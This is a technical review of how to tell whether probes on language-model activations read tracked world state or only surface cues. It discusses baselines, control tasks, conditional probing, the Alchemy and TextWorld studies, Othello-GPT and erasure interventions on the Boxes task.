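The result also depends on what the classifier counts. If it counts five-word sequences, it can learn from "the watch into Box 1" that the watch is in Box 1. For location, the most useful text-only baselines are probably two hand-written rules, one that predicts the first place written beside each object and one that predicts the last.

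*Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes with text-only classifiers on 220 queries whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. The probes, trained on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a query calls for, got all three parts of the label right 60 per cent of the time. Classifiers based on word counts, short word sequences and sentence embeddings did so 36 to 39 per cent of the time.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only word frequencies, did nearly as well as a probe on the model's activations. AUC (also called AUROC) is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. For responses from a Gemma model, the TF-IDF classifier reached an AUC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation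 probe.

A probe may also beat a text-only classifier just by picking up the answer the model is about to give. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict when a misleading shortcut would affect a model's answers to physics questions. Its probe beat TF-IDF, a text-only baseline, by 0.11 AUROC, but beat a classifier based on the model's uncertainty by only 0.033, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.141. A location probe should therefore also be compared with the model's own next-word scores, which Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes never beat.

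Comparing a probe with a text classifier is unfair if the probe's best layer is chosen on the test set, because the probe then gets one attempt per layer while the classifier gets only one. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probed for a model's decision about whether to intervene, avoided this by choosing layers within the training data. Its probes beat the text classifier modestly before the model wrote out its reasoning and substantially afterwards. The later comparison is fair only if the text classifier also receives the written reasoning, because that text may state the decision.

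### An untrained network

An untrained network has the same architecture as the model but random weights, so probing it measures what a classifier can read before the network has learned anything. That can be a lot, because each word still has its own vector and attention in an untrained transformer usually weights all earlier tokens roughly equally, so traces of the object names still reach the final "the". An untrained network is a reasonable baseline for mention, but a weak one for declared location, which also requires linking objects to boxes.

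Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, show how high this baseline can be. They used linear probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word vectors. The probes were 97.2 per cent accurate on the first layer and 96.6 per cent on the second. Probes on an untrained recurrent network with the same word vectors reached 96.3 per cent. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can usually predict its part of speech.

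A simpler baseline can outperform a probe on an untrained network. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) tried to predict which of an AI agent's tool calls depended on earlier ones. A probe on an untrained network reached an AUROC of 0.755, while a classifier given only five numbers about the calls' positions reached 0.792. The customer-service tasks tended to follow a fixed sequence, in which the agent found the user, looked up an order and then changed or canceled it. A probe could therefore have beaten the untrained network by using only the calls' positions.

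When a probe fails, the more useful comparison is with a network trained directly to represent the state. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, used reinforcement learning to train small networks to control a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it receives symbols. One task was to make the number of 1s in a sequence even. With a weak training method, the probe for the current state was only 1 or 2 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state. A recurrent network of the same design, trained directly on the states, got every state right, so the architecture did not cause the probe's failure. Tang and colleagues have no comparison of this kind, so we can't yet rule out the architecture as the cause of their failed global probes.

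Allchin also found that the probe usually failed on automata in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, even though the networks could represent the state. It failed on 86 of the 103 such automata held out for testing. Swapping two boxes is an event of this type, but "Move the apple to Box 1" isn't, because the apple ends up there wherever it was before. Allchin's networks learned from sparse rewards, not text, so the result is only a reason to test language models on the two kinds of event separately.

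### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe might also succeed because it has memorized its training data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Every occurrence of a word had the same label, whatever its context, so the probe could do well only by identifying words and memorizing their labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

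selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its slightly higher accuracy could easily come from its greater capacity. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first-layer probe relied more on word identity.

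A probe can have high selectivity without reading the intended property if another property predicts the labels. In such cases, Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates a probe succeeds because the activations encode the property is too strong. In the nine-object example, a probe that detects only mention is right about whether an object is in some box for 99 of the 100 objects. It would do no better than guessing on random labels, so its selectivity would be high even though it wouldn't be reading location. In the tool-call study, even a probe on an untrained network beat its random-label controls by 0.159.

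Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random label, doesn't transfer directly to Tang and colleagues' Boxes probes. Those probes always read the vector at the same word, "the", so every input would get the same label. The researcher has to assign the random labels to whatever the probe might be using instead.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes relied only on position. The probes predicted which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link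 between labels and individual states. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The second control would work well for location. A researcher could take all the texts in which the apple starts in Box 0 and shuffle the labels for its current box among them, then do the same for each other starting box. A probe that reads only the declared starting box would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, while a probe that reads the current location would do worse. To also rule out a probe that reads the last place written, the researcher would shuffle only among texts that share both that place and the starting box.

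How the labels are shuffled therefore determines what the control rules out. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probed small networks for three kinds of changing state: parity, the state of nested brackets, and the arrangement of three items. As a control, it swapped whole series of labels between sequences. Control accuracy stayed at about 50, 24 and 18 per cent, as expected from position alone, while the real probes scored between 94 and 100 per cent. This rules out that the real probes relied only on position. But parity depends only on how many 1s the input contains, so a probe could pass the parity test without using their order.

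### The dispute over simple probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, defend powerful probes against the usual preference for simple ones. They define probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much a representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains when R is known. An imperfect probe underestimates the information R carries about the label, even if the probe is simple and selective. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be penalized for memorizing well, since memorization is part of knowing a language.

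By their argument, as they say themselves, vectors that differ for every sentence contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentences do. This would make the probe comparison pointless for the Boxes task, because a perfect probe could recover every object's location, even from an untrained network, as long as different texts produce different vectors at the final "the". The gap that Tang and colleagues found between mention and global probes can exist only for probes of limited power.

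Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model might make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease. As an alternative to control tasks, they keep the labels and replace the representation with a simpler one, such as a fixed vector for each word. On part-of-speech labels, the language model BERT beat one set of fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task. They write the probe's loss as

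loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the true probabilities p. Since H(T) is fixed, the loss can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe fits it well.

Zhu and Rudzicz also show that, in theory, random labels and simplified representations lead to nearly the same error. They report that the two methods agree closely in practice too, but their numbers are less convincing. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the two methods were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They consider this good because scoring the same method by accuracy and by loss gave similarly low correlations, but that may only mean that all these rankings are noisy.

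In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity conflicted with other tests. The paper's method, which uses a learned prompt in place of a separate classifier, scored 74 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked it the least prone to learning the task itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, since a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes their random labels easier to learn.

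*Pareto Probing* (2020) takes a middle position and proposes reporting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity. If the global probes' accuracy rose sharply with a small hidden layer, the final vector might hold locations in a non-linear form. If it rose only with a very large probe, the probe might be working out the locations itself.

None of these proposals separates mention from location. A linear probe can be simple and selective yet read only mention, while a more powerful probe can recover the location from any record of the text. The researcher also has to specify which information shouldn't count.

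### What the activations add to a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, answer the argument from mutual information with the example of an encrypted document. It contains as much information about its topic as the decrypted version, but the decrypted version is more useful because the decryption is already done. They therefore measure only the information that a stated family of probes, such as linear probes, can use.

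Their method, conditional probing, trains one probe on a baseline B together with the activations h, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. Perf is the score on held-out data. If the baseline is the mention vector m, which has a 1 for every object that the text has named and a 0 for the others, the result is

gain = Perf([m; h]) − Perf([m; 0])

This differs from comparing a probe on h with a probe on m. Suppose a model's activations record only which objects someone has removed, and the task is to predict which of the 100 objects in the example are in a box. The table gives the calculated scores.

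| What the probe receives | Right out of 100 | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention vector | 99 | yes for all named objects, wrong about the jar |
| Activations | 92 | no for every object |
| Both | 100 | yes for named objects that nobody removed |

Subtracting the mention score from the activation score gives −7, which wrongly suggests that the activations are useless. Conditional probing gives +1, a small gain because mention alone gets only one object wrong, which the activations identify correctly. Over the nine named objects alone, the score rises from 89 to 100 per cent.

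Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo. The ordinary comparison, measured against the word vectors, gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditioning on the word vectors changed these figures to 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss between layers was information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a larger, transformer-based model, part-of-speech information that wasn't in the word vectors also lasted into deeper layers than the ordinary comparison suggested.

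A gain over the mention vector still doesn't establish that a probe reads the current location. The researcher can make the baseline stronger.

| Baseline | What a gain rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mention vector | reading only which objects the text named | declared location, last written place |
| First place written beside each object | reading only the declared location | last written place |
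| First and last places written beside each object | reading only those two places | adding up events, reading the model's next word |

Conditional probing with a linear probe can also miss relevant information. Suppose the baseline gives the apple's declared location, either Box 1 or Box 3, and the activations record only whether someone has swapped those two boxes. Together they determine where the apple is, but a swap is evidence for Box 3 if the apple started in Box 1 and for Box 1 if it started in Box 3. A linear probe has to give the swap the same weight in both cases, so the gain over the baseline would be zero. A probe with a small hidden layer could combine the two facts.

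Small samples can also make these comparisons unreliable. When the tool-call study added the untrained network's activations to its five positional numbers, AUROC fell by 0.053, although in theory extra information can't make the best possible prediction worse. The probe probably fitted noise in the thousands of extra inputs. *Confidence Without Cause* had only 135 families of questions. Adding hidden states to a model that used no activations raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95 per cent interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137.

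### Six states of a login session

An experiment published as a forum post in August 2026 applied several of these comparisons to a changing fact that the text never states. The experimenters generated about 4,000 records, each of an AI agent's session on a website. The agent could read at any time but could write only after logging in. Three failed logins locked the account permanently, and logging out reset the count. So a session was always in one of six states: logged in, locked, rule broken, or logged out with zero, one or two failures.

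The third failed login produced the same error message as the first two, so no single message revealed the lockout. The experimenters ran the records through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and trained linear probes to predict the state after each event. They put each session entirely in either the training set or the test set.

They also scored the probe separately on positions where the events so far could have led to more than one state, depending on their order. For example, after a login and a logout, the user is logged in or out depending on which came last.

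| Method | All positions | Positions where order matters |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state | 20% | not reported |
| Word counts | 76.9% | 53% |
| Order-blind ceiling | not reported | 60.4% |
| Probe | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The choice of baseline makes a large difference to how impressive the probe looks. Allchin measures a probe by the share of the possible improvement over a baseline that it achieves:

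(probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The login probe achieves 86 per cent of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state, and 51 per cent of the possible improvement over word counts. Where order matters, it achieves 52 per cent of the possible improvement over the best score possible without using order.

Word counts can't exceed 60.4 per cent on these positions, and the probe's 20-point margin over that ceiling is good evidence that its input reflects the order of events. The margin doesn't show that the model updated a record after each event, because the latest login or logout is often enough to tell whether the user is logged in, just as the last place named is often enough to locate an apple. A text-only rule that found the latest relevant event would have been a much stronger baseline than word counts.

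The untrained network scored much lower, and its scores fell in deeper layers. The experimenters also ran a control task with arbitrary labels that depended only on how a record was phrased. Early layers did well on it, so part of their high accuracy on the real task came from memorized templates. The fourth layer scored highest on the real task, but the experimenters used the eighteenth for the rest of the analysis because they trusted its lower scores more. The post doesn't make clear which layer the scores of 88.6 and 80.8 per cent come from. If they come from the fourth, memorized templates may have raised them.

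The probe could not reliably distinguish "two failures" from "locked". It identified "zero failures" and "logged in" about 96 per cent of the time, but "two failures" only 70 per cent of the time, and most of those errors were "locked". When the experimenters restricted the choice to those two states at the positions where order matters, accuracy was 50.8 per cent, and no other layer did meaningfully better than chance. With new wording and the rules stated at the start, accuracy was 56 per cent. The experimenters conclude that the model doesn't store the count. Linear probes on one vector at a time can't establish that, because the model might encode the failures separately at the tokens where they occurred.

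The errors also depended on how many turns had passed since the last failed login. Immediately after it, the probe recognized "two failures" 82 per cent of the time, but after five to eight uneventful turns it did so only 10 per cent of the time. For "locked", accuracy rose from 59 to as much as 96 per cent. The experimenters think the model became more certain of a lockout. But a lockout is permanent, so the locked sessions may have contained more long uneventful stretches, and the probe could have learned from its training data to associate those stretches with "locked". Giving both states the same distribution of uneventful turns would test this.

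### When two probes disagree about an error

When a probe outputs "locked" after two failures, either the model has encoded the wrong state or the probe is guessing. The login probe's confidence didn't distinguish these cases, since it was 79 to 93 per cent on the errors the experimenters examined. They therefore trained two new probes on separate halves of the training data and compared their outputs wherever the original probe had been wrong. If the activations clearly encoded a wrong state, both probes should usually find it. The two probes agreed only 34 per cent of the time, and agreement did not exceed 62 per cent for any pair of confused states.

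The low agreement makes it unlikely that most errors reflect a clear but mistaken record in the model. The test takes little work and would also suit the global probes of Tang and colleagues. But low agreement has other causes. Each new probe had half the training data, and the test covers only positions where the original probe failed, which are likely to be hard for any probe. Researchers should therefore also report how often the two probes agree where the original was right. High agreement wouldn't prove that the model holds a false record either, because both probes could have learned the same shortcut. For example, if uneventful turns had reliably pushed both probes towards "locked", the probes would have agreed on many of those errors. The low agreement is hard to reconcile with such a regular drift, and the post doesn't explain it.

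The experiment has had no formal peer review, covers one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and uses artificial sessions that the model only read. It included no intervention to test whether the model used the state the probe recovered. It also concerns session state, not location, and its clearest failure may not carry over because telling two failures from three requires counting, while locating an object in the ordinary Boxes texts doesn't. Texts with several swaps would be a closer comparison.

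## Do earlier findings of world state in language models pass these tests?

Before the Boxes task existed, researchers had reported that networks trained only to predict text or game moves encode the state of a small world. Li, Nye and Andreas reported this in 2021 for language models reading about beakers and rooms, and a separate group reported it in 2022 for a network trained on the board game Othello. Neither study included all the comparisons researchers would now expect, but both published enough numbers to estimate how much of the probe scores could come from mentions or declared states.

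### Beakers and rooms

Li, Nye and Andreas studied BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). Both models have an encoder, which turns the input text into vectors, and a decoder, which uses those vectors to generate the output. The researchers trained the models to continue the kinds of text described below, then froze the encoder and trained linear probes on its vectors.

The Alchemy texts begin with the contents of seven beakers, in phrases such as "the first beaker has 2 green". Instructions written by people then say to drain, pour or mix. To find out what a beaker held at the end, the probe averaged the vectors for the tokens of that beaker's opening description. It compared this average, h, with the encoder's vector e(v, c) for a sentence saying that the beaker has amount v of color c, and chose the amount and color with the highest value of

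e(v, c) · (Wh + a)

where training sets W and a.

The TextWorld texts are records of computer-generated text games in which a player walks through rooms, opens chests and picks things up. The probe classified statements such as "the chest is open" as true, false or unknown, using the average vector over all mentions of the entities involved. In both datasets, an entity (or, in TextWorld, a pair of entities) counted as correct only if the probe got every statement about it right. A whole state counted as correct only if the probe got every statement about that state right. The table gives percentages.

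| Method | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

General pretraining mattered more than the extra training on these texts. T5 without the extra training scored 74.1 per cent on Alchemy entities, while a network trained only on the Alchemy texts scored 62.8 per cent, about the same as assuming that nothing had changed. The T5 probe achieved 34 per cent of the possible improvement over the best simple guess in the table on Alchemy entities, and 83 per cent on TextWorld entities.

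### Unchanged, emptied and refilled beakers

Kim and Schuster reanalyzed the Alchemy results two years later, using model outputs that Belinda Li shared. In 62.7 per cent of cases, the beaker ended with its initial contents. In another 24.9 per cent, it started with liquid and ended empty, often because of an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", which reveals the final state. In the remaining 12.4 per cent, it ended with new contents. The probe correctly identified the final state of 86.8 per cent of the unchanged and emptied beakers, but only 3.1 per cent of those with new contents.

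An error analysis in the original paper fits this. The BART probe was wrong about 13.3 per cent of the unchanged beakers and 44.6 per cent of the changed ones. If it almost never identified new contents, nearly all of the 55 per cent of changed beakers it got right must have been emptied ones. That would mean it identified about four in five emptied beakers. When the probe was wrong, it gave the initial contents 37 per cent of the time and "empty" 63 per cent, so its answers were in effect limited to "unchanged" and "empty". A rule that always chose correctly between those two answers would score 87.6 per cent, about 12 points more than the probes.

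The design of the probe also favored the declared contents. If nothing happens to a beaker, the true statement about it uses almost the same words as its opening description, so the probe can succeed by matching words. That would explain why an untrained network did slightly better than assuming no change. When the researchers replaced the encoded sentences with hand-made features for the beaker's position and the amount of each color, BART's score fell to 45.7 per cent, well below the score for assuming no change.

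Li, Nye and Andreas offer a possible answer to this kind of criticism in their appendix. They trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the encoder's vectors, and it got 53.5 per cent of whole states right, compared with 7.6 per cent for the linear probe and zero for a decoder on an untrained network. They suggest the encoder may hold some of the state in a non-linear form. However, a decoder is powerful enough to do much of the tracking itself, and the untrained network is a poor check on this. In Kim and Schuster's training experiments, the pretrained T5 learned the Boxes task, but a T5 with random starting weights mostly learned to answer that the boxes were empty. Pretraining therefore makes the task easier to learn, even if the encoder hasn't already worked out the answer.

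The original team doesn't appear to have published a reply. Their paper reported the no-change baseline and warned that the error analysis couldn't distinguish the probe's mistakes from the model's. The later breakdown greatly changes how to interpret the Alchemy score, because its 12-point lead over that baseline could come entirely from recognizing that someone had emptied a beaker.

### Reading a chest from a key

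The TextWorld probes judged only entities that the text mentioned, so detecting mention wouldn't have helped them much. But many facts in these games rarely or never vary. Kim and Schuster give the example of a chest drawer that is in the bedroom in every game. By their count, giving the most common answer from the training games is right 88.5 per cent of the time. They don't explain why this is higher than the 81.8 per cent in the original paper, but either figure makes the probes' 96.9 per cent less impressive.

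The scores for whole states are harder to dismiss. Always giving the most frequent answers gets 1.8 per cent of them right, and the probe on an untrained network gets 11.3 per cent, while the probes on BART and T5 get about 50 per cent. The trained encoders must therefore hold something about the particular game, but it might be only the last state written beside each object. A probe can read that the chest is closed from the sentence "You close the chest" alone. Li, Nye and Andreas argue that shared words can't explain everything, because only about half of the actions share words with any of the statements, and each action changes several statements but overlaps with one at most. In their example, closing the chest makes "closed" true and "open" false. But a probe that had learned that these are opposites would get both from the one sentence.

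The labels may also favor probes on BART, because some of them reflect what another BART model can guess. A player who has never entered the kitchen can't know what is in it, so the researchers trained that model to estimate which facts a reader could infer from the text.

Another experiment tested whether a model stores an entity's state at that entity's own mentions. The researchers paired entities at random and trained a probe to read one entity's state from mentions of the other, such as whether a chest was open from mentions of an old key. They compared this probe with the ordinary one on texts that mentioned both entities.

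| Where the probe reads | BART, entities | BART, whole states | T5, entities | T5, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the entity itself | 91.3% | 50.2% | 94.6% | 53.8% |
| Mentions of another entity | 88.9% | 50.2% | 93.2% | 50.4% |

Using the wrong mentions lowers the probe's score by only 1 to 3 points. The encoder may spread information about the whole room over many tokens, so that the vector at "key" also records what happened to the chest. This would support the claim that the encoder represents the state of the game, but not the claim that it keeps each entity's state at that entity's mentions. A less favorable explanation is that the probe might combine the usual state of a chest with a general clue, such as how far the game has progressed, that it could get from almost any token. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by comparing two games that differ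 only in whether the player closes the chest, and checking whether the probe's answer from the vector at "key" changes.

In Alchemy, a probe reading from another beaker's description barely beat the 32.4 per cent scored by always guessing the most frequent final state. A probe that read only the declared contents would give the same result, because the words "2 green" appear in the first beaker's description and nowhere else in the opening.

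### Making two beakers empty

The same study also tested whether the decoder uses the information in these vectors. The researchers wrote pairs of texts with the same opening description. The first text then described draining the first beaker completely, and the second described doing the same to the second beaker. They ran the encoder on both texts, then replaced the first run's vectors for the second beaker's opening description with those from the second run. No text had produced this combination of vectors. If the vectors represent current contents, the decoder should now treat both beakers as empty and avoid writing instructions that drain, pour or mix either one.

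| Vectors given to the decoder | BART, instructions that fit two empty beakers | T5, instructions that fit two empty beakers |
|---|---|---|
| First beaker drained | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Second beaker drained | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Mixture | 57.7% | 75.4% |

The mixture raised the share by about 37 points for both models. The two texts had identical opening words, so the copied vectors must have differed because of the later sentence. This is good evidence that the vectors contained more than mention and declared contents, and that the decoder used the extra information.

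Kim and Schuster object that the copied vectors always came from a text that drained the beaker completely. The vectors might record only that the word "drain" applied to the beaker, and not what it now contains. They recommend repeating the experiment with operations that don't reveal the result. For example, one text could pour some green liquid into a beaker and the other the same amount of red. If the decoder's next instructions suited the new mixture, the vectors would have to contain more than a marker like "drained".

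### Why an encoder's first mention can hold later events

In the encoders of BART and T5, every token can attend to the words on both sides of it. The vectors for "the first beaker has 2 green" can therefore contain information from an instruction three sentences later. This is why Li, Nye and Andreas could look for a beaker's final contents at its first mention.

On a left-to-right model such as CodeLlama-13B, the same probe could at best learn which final contents are most common for each declared amount and color, because the model's vectors for the opening can't reflect later events. The intervention would change nothing, because it would replace each vector with an exact copy of itself. A positive result for an encoder therefore doesn't carry over to today's text generators, which mostly work from left to right, and it doesn't conflict with Tang and colleagues' evidence against a running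 record.

### Occupied squares and colored discs

Othello allows a cleaner separation of mention and state. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color. Discs never leave the board, so a square stays occupied once the game record has named it. This makes "occupied" almost exactly a mention label. The only exceptions are the four central squares, which are occupied from the start and which no move ever names. A disc's color can change repeatedly, so color is a matter of state.

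Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small left-to-right transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, each written as a list of squares. The network was given no information about the board or the rules, but its top choice for the next move was illegal just 0.01 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves from the training data, the rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network hadn't just memorized games. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's vector at the latest move.

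They were aware that occupancy was too easy. A linear function of the moves can tell whether a square is occupied, they note, so they scored only the three-way classification. But that score still gives credit for knowing which squares are occupied. In their data, always answering "empty" is right 53 per cent of the time. A probe that knew exactly which squares held discs and tossed a coin for the colors would score

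0.53 + 0.47 × 1/2 = 0.765

or about 77 per cent. Their linear probes scored between 77 and 80 per cent, so they may have read little except mention. Probes with a hidden layer reached 98 per cent, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never exceeded 75 per cent. If all the remaining errors concerned color, the best non-linear probe had the right color for about 96 per cent of the discs.

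The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player whose turn it is and those of the opponent. Linear probes then scored up to 99.6 per cent. Whether a disc is black depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine the two facts. The choice of labels might also have contributed to the global probes' failure in the Boxes task.

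Nanda and colleagues also tested occupancy on its own. Their probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 76.8 per cent of the time before the first attention heads and 98.9 per cent of the time immediately after them, so one round of attention was enough to spread the list of played squares. They confirmed this from the network's weights by comparing, for each square, the probe's direction for "empty" with the vector that attention heads output when a player takes that square. The two were nearly opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 is exactly opposite.

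Color took longer. The three-way score rose from 90.9 per cent at the earliest layer to 99.6 per cent near the end. Nanda and colleagues don't report accuracy on color alone. If 47 per cent of the squares are occupied, as in the earlier data, and the probe makes few mistakes about occupancy, it gets about 81 per cent of the colors right at the earliest layer and 99 per cent at the best one. The three-way score rose only about half as much, so it understates the improvement on color.

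The later study's comparison with an untrained network is less useful. The probe trained on that network scored only 34 to 37 per cent, far below the score for always answering "empty" in the earlier study, so it apparently failed to learn even the most common answer.

### Colors that change

A probe that gets colors right might be reading the color each disc had when a player first placed it, which is like reading an object's declared location. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) addresses this by calculating what the board would look like if no disc ever changed color and using that as a baseline, so any probe score above it has to come from information about flips. The comparison supported the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board most strongly when the labels were "mine" and "theirs". Alchemy's no-change baseline works the same way, but the Othello baseline is stricter because it includes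 every played square.

*From States to Dynamics* (2026) separates the two questions within a single probe. The probe gives each square three scores, ℓ(mine), ℓ(theirs) and ℓ(empty), from which the paper calculates

ownership = ℓ(mine) − ℓ(theirs)

occupancy = ½(ℓ(mine) + ℓ(theirs)) − ℓ(empty)

When a disc changes color, ownership should change sign while occupancy stays positive. The paper uses these measures to plot the probe's output on games mostly drawn from the probe's training data, so the plots don't measure accuracy on new games. Any Othello study could easily report both measures on held-out games.

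It would be especially useful for very small networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on an Othello-GPT with one layer. A single layer has little room to work through a long series of flips, so much of the probe's success may come from identifying which squares are occupied and the colors of discs that never flipped.

Direct evidence shows that the full network uses color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations until their probe reported a different color for one square, then counted how many of the network's top choices were wrong for the altered board. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the change to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a probe's direction to the activations. They tested mention by erasing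 a disc, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02, and state by changing a disc's color, which reduced them from 2.72 to 0.10. Changing the color leaves the square occupied, so a network that used only the list of played squares wouldn't have responded.

However, the network doesn't always seem to need the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had the right set of legal moves in a layer before the one where their probe could read all 64 squares correctly. Late in a game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move. The network could therefore identify many legal moves from which squares are empty and some simple facts about their neighbors. It still used the colors to some extent, since changing them late in the game continued to have the expected effect.

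*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with larger and more varied models, including T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also reported evidence that the models represent the board internally. These models, too, were trained on Othello moves.

### A whole board but not seven boxes

Othello-GPT works from left to right, yet a linear probe can recover the state of all 64 squares from a single vector of 512 numbers. The global probes couldn't recover the contents of seven boxes from CodeLlama-13B's much longer vectors, so the left-to-right design can't be the whole reason they failed.

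The training is a more likely reason. Othello-GPT has to predict a legal move at every turn, and whether a move is legal can depend on discs almost anywhere on the board, so it helps to have the whole board represented each time. A model completing "Box 1 contains the" needs to track only one box, which fits the suggestion by Tang and colleagues that models tend to compute only what is relevant to their goal. Othello-GPT was also trained on millions of games of Othello and nothing else, whereas CodeLlama-13B had no special training for the Boxes texts.

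The Boxes task could be used to test this explanation. Its generator produces only operations that are possible, so the only number that can follow "Remove the jar from Box" is that of the box holding the jar. A researcher could train a small left-to-right transformer to continue whole stories, including the operations, and then train global probes on it. The stories would have to include swaps, so that the last box written beside the jar isn't always the right answer. If the probes succeeded, CodeLlama-13B probably lacks a global record because of what it learned to predict.

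## Does the model use the location that a probe can read?

Othello-GPT produced different moves when researchers edited its activations to change the color that a probe read for one disc. For language models and the Boxes task, most of the evidence so far comes from probe scores, which show only correlation. To test whether a model uses the location, researchers need to change the encoded location and check that the answer changes as predicted while everything else stays the same.

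Li, Nye and Andreas intervened by mixing vectors from two texts about beakers. A more targeted method changes only the part of a vector that a probe responds to.

### Erasing what a probe reads

Suppose that a linear probe reads from a vector h whether someone has removed the jar, and that w is its list of weights, scaled to length 1. The part of h that affects the probe is (w · h)w. Subtracting it gives

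h′ = h − (w · h)w

Since w · h′ = 0 for every text, the probe now always gives the same output. The researcher replaces h with h′ and lets the model continue. If a probe has several sets of weights, the researcher subtracts from h everything that lies along any of them, which is called projecting into the null space.

If the model relies on this signal to leave out the jar, it should now list the jar among the contents of Box 2. It should still list the clock, which nobody touched. If it leaves out the clock, the erasure has probably damaged something else.

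### One removal, two signals

Tang and colleagues ran this test with their probes, which classify each object-box pair as not existing, existing or removed. For "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probe for the jar and Box 2 should output "removed". The probes did well at both the object's name and the box number, so the model could be using either signal.

The two signals can't mean the same thing, because "jar" comes before "Box 2" in the instruction. The vector at "jar" can record at most that the instruction removes the jar, while the vector at the box number can record that the jar left Box 2.

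For each operation, Tang and colleagues took 100 texts that the model had answered correctly and erased the signal in one layer at a time. The table shows the results for CodeLlama-13B in the early layers, where erasure worked best.

| Signal erased | At the object's name | At the box number |
|---|---|---|
| "removed", after REMOVE | the removed object returns and the others stay | the removed object stays out |
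| "exists", after PUT | the new object disappears, often along with the original ones | the new object disappears and the others stay |

So the model leaves out the jar because of a signal that the jar was removed, which doesn't specify the box it was removed from. The probe at the box number reads information closer to the true state, but the model doesn't seem to need it.

Tang and colleagues tried several other ways to restore the jar to the model's answer by intervening at the box number. They erased the signal in many layers at once, reversed it, and strengthened the "exists" signal instead, but none of these worked. The failure for REMOVE is more informative because the same method, applied at a box number, did change answers for PUT. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

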